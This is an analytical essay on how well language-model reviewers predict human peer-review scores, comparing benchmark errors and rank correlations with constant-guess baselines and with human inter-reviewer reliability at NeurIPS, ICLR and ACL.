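*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on 13 reviewing tasks, using 240 papers from 17 fields. In two of the tasks, the model reads a paper and rates its soundness or presentation with a single number from 1 to 4, without explanation. Each of these two tasks has only 32 questions. The paper reports the mean absolute error (MAE) but gives no constant guess for comparison.

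| Model, given the text of the paper | Soundness MAE | Presentation MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B (two versions), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, OVIS2-8B, OVIS2-16B | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Six models from four families have the same pair of errors, 0.47 and 0.44. With 32 questions and whole-number scores, these are 15/32 and 14/32. Most likely, all six models gave every paper the same score, probably a 3. That would produce the 0.47 error if, for example, 17 papers had a human soundness score of 3 and the other 15 had a 2 or a 4.

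This is inferred from the averages; Gao and colleagues don't report it. Different sets of answers can produce the same total error, but it would be a strange coincidence if that happened for six models on two tasks. When the models received the pages as images instead of text, eight of 15 had this same pair of errors.

The error of 0.00 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is best ignored. It would mean that one of the smallest models matched all 64 human scores, but the same model was among the worst at predicting overall scores, and its errors when it received images were 0.47 and 0.44, like the other models'. Probably the model gave no usable answers in the text version and the software recorded the missing errors as zero. The same table also mistakenly gives two accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-72B as fractions (0.69 and 0.64) among percentages such as 67.08, and the group averages mix the two formats.

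Gao and colleagues were surprised that small and mid-sized models beat large ones on soundness and presentation. The average soundness error rose with model size, from 0.35 for the smallest group to 0.51, 0.59 and then 0.70 for the largest. Without the suspicious zeros, the smallest group averages 0.47 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation, almost exactly the errors of the presumed constant guess, and no group beats that guess. Apart from the zeros, the only individual result with text that beats it is Claude Sonnet 4's presentation error of 0.41, where the total error over 32 papers is one point lower.

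So the small models probably did well because they didn't try to distinguish between papers. The large models gave other scores and had a higher MAE, either because they misjudged papers or because they scored too high or too low overall. MAE alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Another task in the benchmark suggests that the large models are, if anything, better at ranking papers. Given two papers with different decisions, such as a rejection and an acceptance for a talk, they picked the one with the better decision 68% of the time, compared with 60% and 61% for the two groups of smaller models. Each pair appeared in both orders, so always picking the first paper would get 50%. However, this task has only 96 questions and concerns papers as a whole rather than soundness or presentation.

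Including the reference list reduced DeepSeek-V3's errors from 0.53 to 0.47 for soundness and from 0.47 to 0.44 for presentation, and Gao and colleagues concluded that references help models with these scores. But total error fell by only two points for soundness and one for presentation, and the new errors again match those of the presumed constant guess. The references may only have made the model's answers more uniform.

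### How a model can score above humans

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, a study of how writing style affects automated reviewers, also compared models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. They used a measure of *score alignment* from Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

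alignment = 1 − |*m* − *h*|.

Averaged over papers, this is one minus the MAE as a fraction of the scale, so it has the same weakness as the MAE.

For each paper, Macharla Vasu and colleagues held out one human reviewer, averaged the other reviewers' scores, and measured how close each model and the held-out reviewer came to that average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an alignment of 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the held-out reviewer, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a ten-point range, Claude was off by about 1.2 points and the held-out reviewer by 1.65.

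But a program can beat a human on this measure without judging papers better. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 4, 4, 6 and 6. Each of them is 1.33 points from the average of the other three. A program that always answers 5 is 0.33 points from each of those averages.

Over many papers, the constant guess also pays for the differences between papers. Let σ_w² be the variance among reviewers of the same paper, σ_b² the variance of the papers' underlying scores, and *k* the number of reviewers in the reference average. The expected squared distances from that average are

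held-out human: σ_w² + σ_w²/*k*

constant guess at the overall mean: σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*.

A constant guess beats a human reviewer whenever scores vary less between papers than between reviewers of the same paper. Qin and colleagues' reliability figures for several ICLR 2024 topics imply that this was true there, even in the topic where reviewers agreed most. Claude's lead over the human in 2026 therefore doesn't prove better judgement, and the alignment of 0.882 is hard to interpret without a constant guess's alignment on the same papers.

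Two other things favour the models. They could use any whole number from 1 to 10, while the human reviewers could use only ICLR's even-numbered ratings. Models also tend to avoid extreme scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers did on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions.

Qin and colleagues use a fairer comparison, in which neither the model nor the humans benefit from an averaged target. They compare the model's average distance from each individual reviewer with the average distance between pairs of reviewers. With the basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall scores were on average 1.83 points from an individual reviewer's, while two reviewers' scores were on average 1.40 points apart. A constant guess can still beat the humans on this measure. If the distances are squared, it does so under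 the same condition on the variances.

Fang and colleagues include alignment in the reward when they train their own reviewer, ProReviewer. A program that can't tell papers apart maximizes that part of the reward by always giving the median score, so including alignment could encourage cautious scores. On 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers, ProReviewer's alignment was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the underlying model, and their retrained versions of CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer reached 0.84 to 0.85. They also report the best of four attempts at each paper, which raises one version of DeepReviewer to 0.92, but an editor couldn't pick the best attempt without knowing the human score.

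Macharla Vasu and colleagues report a more informative result for Claude, an AUROC (area under the curve) of 0.71 for separating accepted papers from rejected ones. This means that in random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude gave the accepted paper the higher score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. A constant guess gets 0.5, so Claude's scores contain information about the papers, though there is no matching figure for a human reviewer.

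They also converted the scores into probabilities of acceptance with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to some of the papers and applies it to the rest. This removes most of the effect of a model's general leniency. They then calculated the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Giving every paper a 50% chance yields 0.250. Claude scored 0.215 (14% lower), Gemini 0.238 (5% lower) and GPT-5.5 0.243 (3% lower). GPT-5.5 was closer than Gemini to the human scores but slightly worse at predicting the decisions.

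## How far human reviewers agree with one another

Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and no program can predict the part of a score that depends on which reviewers the paper happened to get. The larger that part is, the lower the limit on how well any automated reviewer can do. The usual measure is the *reliability* of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from differences between papers. With σ_b² again for the variance between papers and σ_w² for the variance among reviewers of one paper,

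reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Almost every figure from real conferences for the correlation between two reviewers' scores of the same paper is below 0.5. If reviewers are interchangeable, a correlation below 0.5 means that guessing the average score for every paper predicts a reviewer's scores with less squared error than using another reviewer's scores.

### The ceiling on a program's accuracy

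The *attenuation formula*, which comes from psychological testing, shows how noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(program's reliability × human reliability).

The true correlation is the one that would remain if noise were removed by averaging over a very large number of reviewers and runs of the program. A program that gives a paper the same score on every run has a reliability of 1, so even if its true correlation is 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the human reliability.

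Averaging several reviewers raises that ceiling. For the mean of *k* reviewers who each have reliability *r*, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With three reviewers and *r* = 0.20, this is 0.60/1.40, or about 0.43, and the ceiling is √0.43, or about 0.65. With *r* = 0.41, it is 1.23/1.82, or about 0.68, and the ceiling is about 0.82.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Ceiling against one reviewer | Reliability of the mean of three | Ceiling against the mean of three |
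|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Suppose a program's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the mean of three reviewers' scores. That corresponds to a true correlation of 0.61 in the first row and 0.49 in the second, because the reviewers' scores are noisier in the first.

Both formulas assume that reviewers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent of one another's and of the program's. The reliability must also be measured on the same kind of papers the program is tested on. The formulas are for ordinary (Pearson) correlations and are only approximate for rank correlations. If reviewers influence one another before settling on their scores, the measured reliability will be too high. A program trained on the reviews of the papers it is tested on can exceed the ceiling, because it has learned part of the noise in those reviews.

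The "true" score here is the average opinion of all suitable reviewers, which may differ from the paper's real quality. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out that two committees that both chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other without being correct. They also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014 and their later citations.

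### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of that conference, had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random. Authors replied separately to each committee. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (25.9%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55.

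Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report a larger version of the experiment from NeurIPS 2021, in which two committees reviewed each of 882 papers. Reviewers and area chairs didn't know that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers (23.0%), while accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. The human benchmark for the AI Scientist's reviewer comes from this experiment.

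Some of these disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if such cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved talks or other special attention. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

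Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 at the end. Reviewers can come to agree more with their own committee without agreeing more with another one.

In the 2014 analysis, Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the scores into three parts: one shared by all reviewers of a paper (1.28), one for each reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and one for individual opinion (1.27). Without the leniency part, about half of the variance is shared, so the reliability is 0.50. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But 0.50 is the reliability of a single reviewer's score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average scores of two three-person committees should then have a correlation of about 0.75. One possible reason for the gap is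 that reviewers had influenced each other, and the model counted the resulting agreement as paper quality.

### The Review Lottery

Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives an estimate of a single reviewer's reliability from the committee correlations. Using the 2021 correlation, Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that one reviewer's reliability was about 0.26 if committees had four reviewers, which was probably the usual number, and 0.32 if they had three. The same calculation for 2014, with three reviewers, gives 0.29.

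Huang's main aim was to estimate how often a second committee would change a decision at ICLR, which has never run such an experiment. The data are 134,912 overall scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. In Huang's model, each paper has a hidden quality and each reviewer sees it with some random error. A set of cut-off points, different for each year, turns the result into a rating on that year's scale. If the error has a variance of 1 and quality has a variance of σ², the share of variance due to the paper is

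ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1).

This ρ serves as a measure of reliability and is unrelated to Spearman's coefficient. It was highest in 2017 (0.58) and lowest in 2021 (0.38), and it did not decline steadily after 2018. In 2025 it was 0.43.

Huang simulated two committees for each paper and turned their scores into accept-or-reject decisions with a formula fitted to ICLR's actual decisions. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year. Increasing each committee from two reviewers to four lowered the disagreement by only five to eight percentage points.

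Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding 118 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors, since the committees could not disagree on those. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest. The simulated committees, based on ICLR 2021 scores, disagreed on 24.0% with three reviewers and 21.9% with four, so they were probably too consistent. One explanation is that the public ICLR scores are the final ones, given after discussion. Another is that area chairs are unpredictable. Adding random variation to the decisions raised disagreement between four-reviewer committees to 25.7%, within the experiment's margin of error.

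The check rules out very reliable reviewers but not very unreliable ones. Setting ρ to 0.7 produced far too little disagreement (11.5%), while setting it to 0.2 produced 25.6%, which also fits the experiment. A ceiling of 0.82 is therefore probably too high for a program tested against the mean of three final scores. Some of the agreement behind it comes from reviewers persuading each other, which a program can't predict from the paper alone. If ICLR reviewers are similar to those at NeurIPS, the NeurIPS estimates of ρ (0.26 and 0.32) would put the ceiling at 0.72 to 0.77.

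### Three very different figures from ICLR

Direct comparisons of ICLR reviewers differ widely in how much agreement they find. Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* reports a correlation of 0.41 between two reviewers in 2025. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.18 over 112,180 pairs of reviews in 2026. For 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer and the mean of the other two, across 36,464 submissions.

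The 2027 figure of 0.20 is the correlation between one reviewer's score and the mean of two others, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with correlations between two individual reviewers. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, one reviewer's correlation with the mean of two others is *r*/√((1 + *r*)/2). A correlation of 0.20 with the mean therefore corresponds to an *r* of about 0.15.

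| | Scores | Reported correlation | Correlation between two reviewers | Ceiling against the mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | final | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| ICLR 2026 | initial | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| ICLR 2027 | initial | 0.20 (one against two) | about 0.15 | 0.59 |

The most obvious difference is that the 2025 scores date from after the authors' replies and the discussion, while the others date from before. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) shows that reviewers' disagreements narrowed after the replies in 2024 and 2025, and that the other reviewers' scores were among the strongest predictors of how a reviewer's score would change. But Huang puts the narrowing at only 9% to 10%. If the spread between papers' scores stayed the same, that would raise a correlation of 0.18 to about 0.2, far below 0.41. Replies may also widen that spread, since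 good papers gain more from them, but it isn't clear by how much.

The rating scale matters too, though less. Most reviewers in 2027 gave one of the two middle ratings, and only 1.5% gave the top one. If their underlying opinions followed a bell curve, rounding them to four ratings in those proportions would lower the correlation between two reviewers by a little under a fifth. Ranking papers instead of scoring them doesn't seem to help much. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2016 disagreed about as often when they ranked their papers as when they scored them, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017).

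Jiang and Ng's sample was small (300 submissions, with 147 in the test set), so their estimate could easily be off by 0.1. But Huang's figure of 0.43 for the same year comes from more than 11,000 papers, so chance probably isn't the main reason for the high correlation. The correlation also depends on which papers are included. When Huang left out withdrawn papers, which tend to have low scores, the 2025 figure fell to 0.37.

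Detection software labeled 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated, so 0.18 isn't purely a measure of human agreement. ICLR also grew very quickly, and newer reviewers may be less consistent. These explanations are hard to separate, and agreement between human reviewers may really have dropped suddenly.

Several studies measure agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gives alphas of 0.56, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.39 for ICLR from 2017 to 2020. For 2021 to 2025, Żurawicki and colleagues found 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, across 46 conferences in several fields, two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61.0%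 of the time. If scores were normally distributed, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.34 between the two reviewers' scores.

Reviewers' ratings can be close together even when they correlate weakly. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports the rating differences for 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers on the even-numbered scale of 2026. The ratings were identical in 34% of pairs and one step (two points) apart in 46%, so 80% of pairs were within one step. The other 20% differed by four points or more. But most ratings are close to the acceptance threshold, where one step can change the decision. Using a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest mean scores, Kitch and Shah estimate that about 30% of the 2026 decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved by one step.

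### Reviewers notice different things

Reviewers disagree partly because they happen to notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used language models to break the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate claims. Only about a third of one committee's claims also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of similar reviewers would find.

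Reviewers also make mistakes. A language model classified 18% of their concrete criticisms as clearly refuted by the paper, but it checked the final version, in which authors may already have fixed the problem. These results suggest that soundness scores could be noisy even if reviewers agreed on what makes a paper sound, since one reviewer may find an error in a proof that two others miss.

### Agreement on single criteria

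All the correlations and alphas so far are for overall scores. Figures for single criteria are scarce, although ICLR publishes each reviewer's soundness, presentation and contribution scores.

The best ones come from the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose program chairs replaced the overall score with two others. *Soundness* had five levels. *Excitement*, which had nine, reflected how interesting the reviewer found the work. The chairs hoped that soundness, as the more objective criterion, would be less noisy. In its peer review report, ACL (2023) gives these alphas for papers with three reviewers:

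| Papers | Soundness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,847 | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| 1,805 accepted | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| 2,042 rejected | 0.116 | 0.134 |

Across all papers, reviewers agree about as much on soundness as on excitement, and their agreement on both is close to that on overall scores at two related conferences (alpha of 0.318 and 0.348). If alpha is treated as the reliability of one reviewer, the highest correlation a predictor could reach with the mean score of three reviewers is 0.76 for both soundness and excitement.

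The alphas are much lower within accepted papers alone or rejected papers alone because the papers in each group differ less from one another, while their reviewers disagree about as much as reviewers do across all papers. No program tested only on accepted papers could reach a correlation above about 0.5 with the mean soundness score.

All three reviewers of an accepted paper agreed on whether it was sound 77% of the time, compared with 37% for excitement. The chairs saw this as some support for their hope, but the higher percentage is mostly a result of how often reviewers call accepted papers sound. If reviewers did so nine times out of ten at random, all three would agree 73% of the time. The alpha for accepted papers on this yes-or-no version of soundness was only 0.03.

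Soundness and excitement scores also had a rank correlation of 0.68. A reviewer's soundness score therefore seems to correlate more strongly with the same reviewer's excitement score than with another reviewer's soundness score. Unsound work is rarely exciting, which explains some of this, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Reviewers' agreement on soundness may partly be agreement about whether the paper is good overall.

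Evidence from journals also gives little reason to expect high agreement on soundness. *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers to judge a paper's accuracy and ignore its importance. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of only 0.19 to 0.20 among the journal's reviewers in each of the first three rounds of review. For comparison, *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites an average of 0.34 from a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal review. The *PLOS ONE* figures are for recommendations rather than ratings of soundness, though, and some reviewers may have considered importance anyway.

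Raw and chance-corrected agreement also differ when experts judge individual review comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on whether a comment was correct in 85.8% of cases and on how significant it was in 59.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. These values imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement on correctness but only 42% on significance.

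There is even less evidence on presentation. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2016 scored clarity separately from quality, novelty and impact, but the published analysis shows their disagreement on each only as a chart. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) covers a neuroscience conference where abstracts received about nine scores each for impact and clarity, and describes reviewer agreement as surprisingly low. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), experts who rated AI-written research agreed somewhat more on presentation (alpha 0.51) and statistical validity (0.48) than on plausibility (0.37). That was a small study of AI output, so it is weak evidence about conference papers.

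The available figures don't establish that models do worst on the criteria that divide human reviewers. At ACL, noise in the human scores would limit a program's accuracy about equally on soundness and excitement. If the program ranked papers much better on one than on the other, something else would have to explain the gap, such as what it can check from the text or what it knows about earlier work. It is less certain that the same holds for soundness and contribution at ICLR, because contribution is a different criterion from excitement. How much noise in the human scores limits accuracy on presentation is still unknown.

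## Soundness, presentation and contribution scores compared across systems

Human reviewers at ACL 2023 agreed about equally well on soundness and excitement, so noise in their scores gives little reason to expect a system to predict one criterion much better than another. The main test of this is DeepReview-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues built from 652 ICLR 2024 submissions and 634 ICLR 2025 submissions. Each system scores a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and these scores are compared with the average human scores for that paper.

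The soundness, presentation and contribution results cover eight automated reviewers. Five use the AI Scientist's prompt with a general-purpose model from late 2024 or early 2025: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The other three are fine-tuned models, DeepReviewer and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of CycleReviewer.

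### Distance from the human scores

The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in points, first for 2024 and then for 2025.

| Reviewer | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist prompt, o1 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| AI Scientist prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| AI Scientist prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
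| AI Scientist prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 1.14 / 1.26 |
| AI Scientist prompt, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 1.30 / 1.38 |
| CycleReviewer 8B | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.41 |
| CycleReviewer 70B | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| DeepReviewer 14B | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

The fine-tuned models are much closer to the human scores than the prompted models are. Even the best prompted result, Claude's 0.44 for soundness in 2024, is slightly worse than the worst fine-tuned result, 0.42.

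Contribution has the largest error in 14 of the 16 combinations of reviewer and year. The exceptions are Gemini and the smaller CycleReviewer in 2025, which both did worst on presentation. DeepReviewer's error is largest for contribution in both years, by at least 0.04 points, which is small but more than chance would usually produce with over 600 papers a year. In 2025, DeepReviewer was no closer to the human contribution scores than the larger CycleReviewer.

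Zhu and colleagues don't report the error of a constant guess, but their figures set an upper limit on it. A program whose scores have a correlation *r* with the human ones can cut the mean squared error (MSE) of a constant guess by a share of at most *r*², so

MSE of the constant guess ≤ MSE of the program / (1 − *r*²).

DeepReviewer's soundness scores in 2024 had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.158 and a rank correlation of 0.32. If the Pearson correlation was about the same, guessing the mean score for every paper would have had an MSE of at most 0.18. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.22 for presentation and 0.24 for contribution.

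All five prompted models were far above these limits in 2024 and above the corresponding limits in 2025. Both versions of CycleReviewer also exceeded the 2024 limits, clearly for soundness (0.24 and 0.25) and narrowly for the other two criteria. Giving every ICLR 2024 paper the average soundness score would therefore have come closer to the human reviewers' scores than CycleReviewer did. DeepReviewer may have done better than a constant guess, but not by much, because with its correlations its root mean squared error can be at most 5% to 8% lower.

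### Errors as a share of the scale

The next table shows each error divided by the width of its scale (three points for a criterion, nine for the overall score), so that the criteria can be compared with the overall score. The results are again given for 2024 and then 2025.

| Reviewer | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18% / 18% | 20% / 19% | 24% / 23% | 19% / 20% |
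| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% / 25% | 19% / 19% | 43% / 46% | 18% / 20% |
| CycleReviewer 70B | 13% / 13% | 12% / 13% | 14% / 13% | 14% / 13% |
| DeepReviewer 14B | 10% / 12% | 11% / 12% | 12% / 14% | 10% / 10% |

By this measure, the larger CycleReviewer does about equally well on every score, and DeepReviewer is slightly better on the overall score than on contribution. DeepSeek-R1's error on contribution is more than twice its error on the overall score.

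Scale width is a crude basis for comparing errors because reviewers don't use the whole scale. On 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers, Qin and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same paper differed on average by 0.64 points on soundness, 0.68 on presentation, 0.63 on contribution and 1.40 on the overall score. These differences are 21%, 23%, 21% and 16% of the scale, so reviewers' overall scores are relatively close together. Dividing DeepReviewer's 2024 errors by these differences instead gives 0.48 for soundness, 0.48 for presentation, 0.58 for contribution and 0.65 for the overall score. The overall score is now DeepReviewer's worst result, although it was one of the two best relative to scale width. Contribution is worse than soundness and presentation on both measures.

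### The order of the papers

Rank correlations give a different picture.

| Reviewer | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist prompt, o1 | 0.19 / −0.04 | 0.07 / −0.28 | 0.11 / 0.17 |
| AI Scientist prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 / −0.08 | 0.02 / −0.08 | 0.03 / −0.01 |
| AI Scientist prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.11 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.28 |
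| AI Scientist prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.16 / −0.07 |
| AI Scientist prompt, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| CycleReviewer 8B | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
| CycleReviewer 70B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| DeepReviewer 14B | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.32 |

DeepReviewer ranks papers about equally well on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not very well on any of them. Its rank correlations for the three criteria in 2024 and 2025 all lie between 0.32 and 0.38. Soundness was its weakest criterion in 2024 but its strongest in 2025, when contribution was weakest. The lowest correlation was 0.32 in both years.

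Zhu and colleagues see a strong link between how well a model predicts the criterion scores and how well it predicts the overall score, and name DeepReviewer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models that do both well. For Claude, this holds only when accuracy is measured by distance from the human scores. Its overall scores were the closest to the human ones among models given the AI Scientist's prompt, but their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.04 and −0.02.

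DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, ranked papers on contribution almost as well as DeepReviewer in 2024, even though its error was three and a half times as large. Its MSE helps to explain this. If R1 overrated every paper, it did so by an average of 1.30 points, which accounts for 1.30², or 1.68, of its MSE of 1.96. The remaining 0.28 comes from errors that differ from paper to paper, and is close to the entire MSE of the larger CycleReviewer (0.27) and not far from DeepReviewer's (0.22).

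R1 probably did overrate nearly every paper. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, its contribution scores averaged 3.66 out of 4, while DeepReviewer's averaged 2.61. Subtracting about 1.3 points from each of R1's scores would have removed most of its disadvantage without any training on reviews. For 2025, the same calculation leaves R1 with an MSE of 0.27, compared with DeepReviewer's 0.26.

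DeepReviewer ranks papers better than CycleReviewer on every criterion in both years. Its longer reasoning can't be the whole reason, because Zhu and colleagues report that its Fast mode, which skips the literature search and the other intermediate steps, also beat CycleReviewer on all three rank correlations. DeepReviewer was also trained on about three times as many papers, most of them from ICLR 2025, and started from a different base model, so the test can't separate the effects of reasoning, training data and base model.

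### How many papers the prompted results rest on

Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate number of papers for the prompted models, but it can be estimated from the reported shares of correct accept-or-reject decisions, since each must be a whole number of papers divided by the number tested. Gemini's 0.5743 for 2024 fits 58 out of 101, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.4259 for 2025 fits 46 out of 108. The 0.4167 for o1 in 2025 fits 20 out of 48, and several percentages in a separate comparison of its reviews with DeepReviewer's also fit 48 papers. The larger CycleReviewer's results fit the full test sets, with 411 correct out of 652 and 430 out of 634.

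Most of the prompted results probably rest on 50 to 110 papers each, which makes their rank correlations very uncertain. When two sets of scores are unrelated, their rank correlation falls within about ±1.96/√(*n* − 1) in 95% of samples of *n* papers. That range is ±0.29 for 48 papers, ±0.20 for 100 and ±0.08 for the full test sets.

The strangest value in the table, o1's −0.28 for presentation in 2025, is just inside that range. Scores unrelated to the human ones would produce a value this far from zero in about one sample in 20, and the table has 30 values for prompted models, so one or two like it are to be expected. The value is therefore weak evidence that o1 tended to prefer papers that humans found badly presented.

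Chance could also explain Gemini's rise on soundness from 0.11 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-V3's fall on presentation from 0.32 to 0.06. Even R1's 0.30 for contribution in 2024 is compatible with a true value from 0.11 to 0.47. The nearly identical result in 2025 makes R1's score more believable, but "almost as well as DeepReviewer" is only a rough description of its performance.

The errors are more secure than the rank correlations. Even with 100 papers, chance can't turn an error of 0.37 into one of 1.30.

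In all six cases where a prompted model has a negative rank correlation, its pairwise accuracy, the benchmark's third measure, is still above 50%, at between 52% and 56%. The calculation probably gives generous credit for ties, which are common when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 4. The benchmark's pairwise accuracies are therefore hard to compare with 50% and a poor basis for ranking the criteria.

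### Whether CycleReviewer had seen the test papers

Weng and colleagues trained both versions of CycleReviewer on ICLR 2024 reviews, and half of DeepReview-Bench comes from the same conference. Zhu and colleagues don't address the overlap. CycleReviewer's training set had about 4,200 papers, while ICLR 2024 had roughly 7,400 public submissions. If both groups had drawn papers at random, more than half of the benchmark's 652 papers from 2024 would have been in that training set.

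Such an overlap should make CycleReviewer look better in 2024 than in 2025. The presentation scores may show a slight effect, as the rank correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.25 for the smaller version and from 0.34 to 0.28 for the larger one. But the soundness results didn't get worse, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Any overlap would have helped CycleReviewer, so it can't explain DeepReviewer's lead.

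DeepReviewer has its own advantage because Zhu and colleagues took the test papers at random from the same two conferences as its training papers. It had therefore learned how reviewers at those conferences scored.

### A larger test with DeepSeek-V3.2

The best criterion-level evidence from a newer model comes from Qin and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with ten prompts on 7,083 papers. Most of the prompted results in DeepReview-Bench use about one-seventieth as many. With a sample of 7,083, chance moves a rank correlation by only about 0.02 in either direction. The table shows five of the ten prompts.

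| Prompt | MAE: soundness | MAE: presentation | MAE: contribution | Rank correlation: soundness | Rank correlation: presentation | Rank correlation: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| With an area chair's advice to be selective | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| With past scores and an instruction to lower ratings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
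| Skeptical reviewer | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Neutral reviewer | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Contribution had the largest error under eight of the ten prompts, as it did in DeepReview-Bench. Presentation had the largest error when the prompt included the area chair's advice, and contribution had the smallest when the prompt told the model to lower its ratings. All ten prompts were tested on the same papers with the same model, so the ranking of criteria by error depends partly on the prompt.

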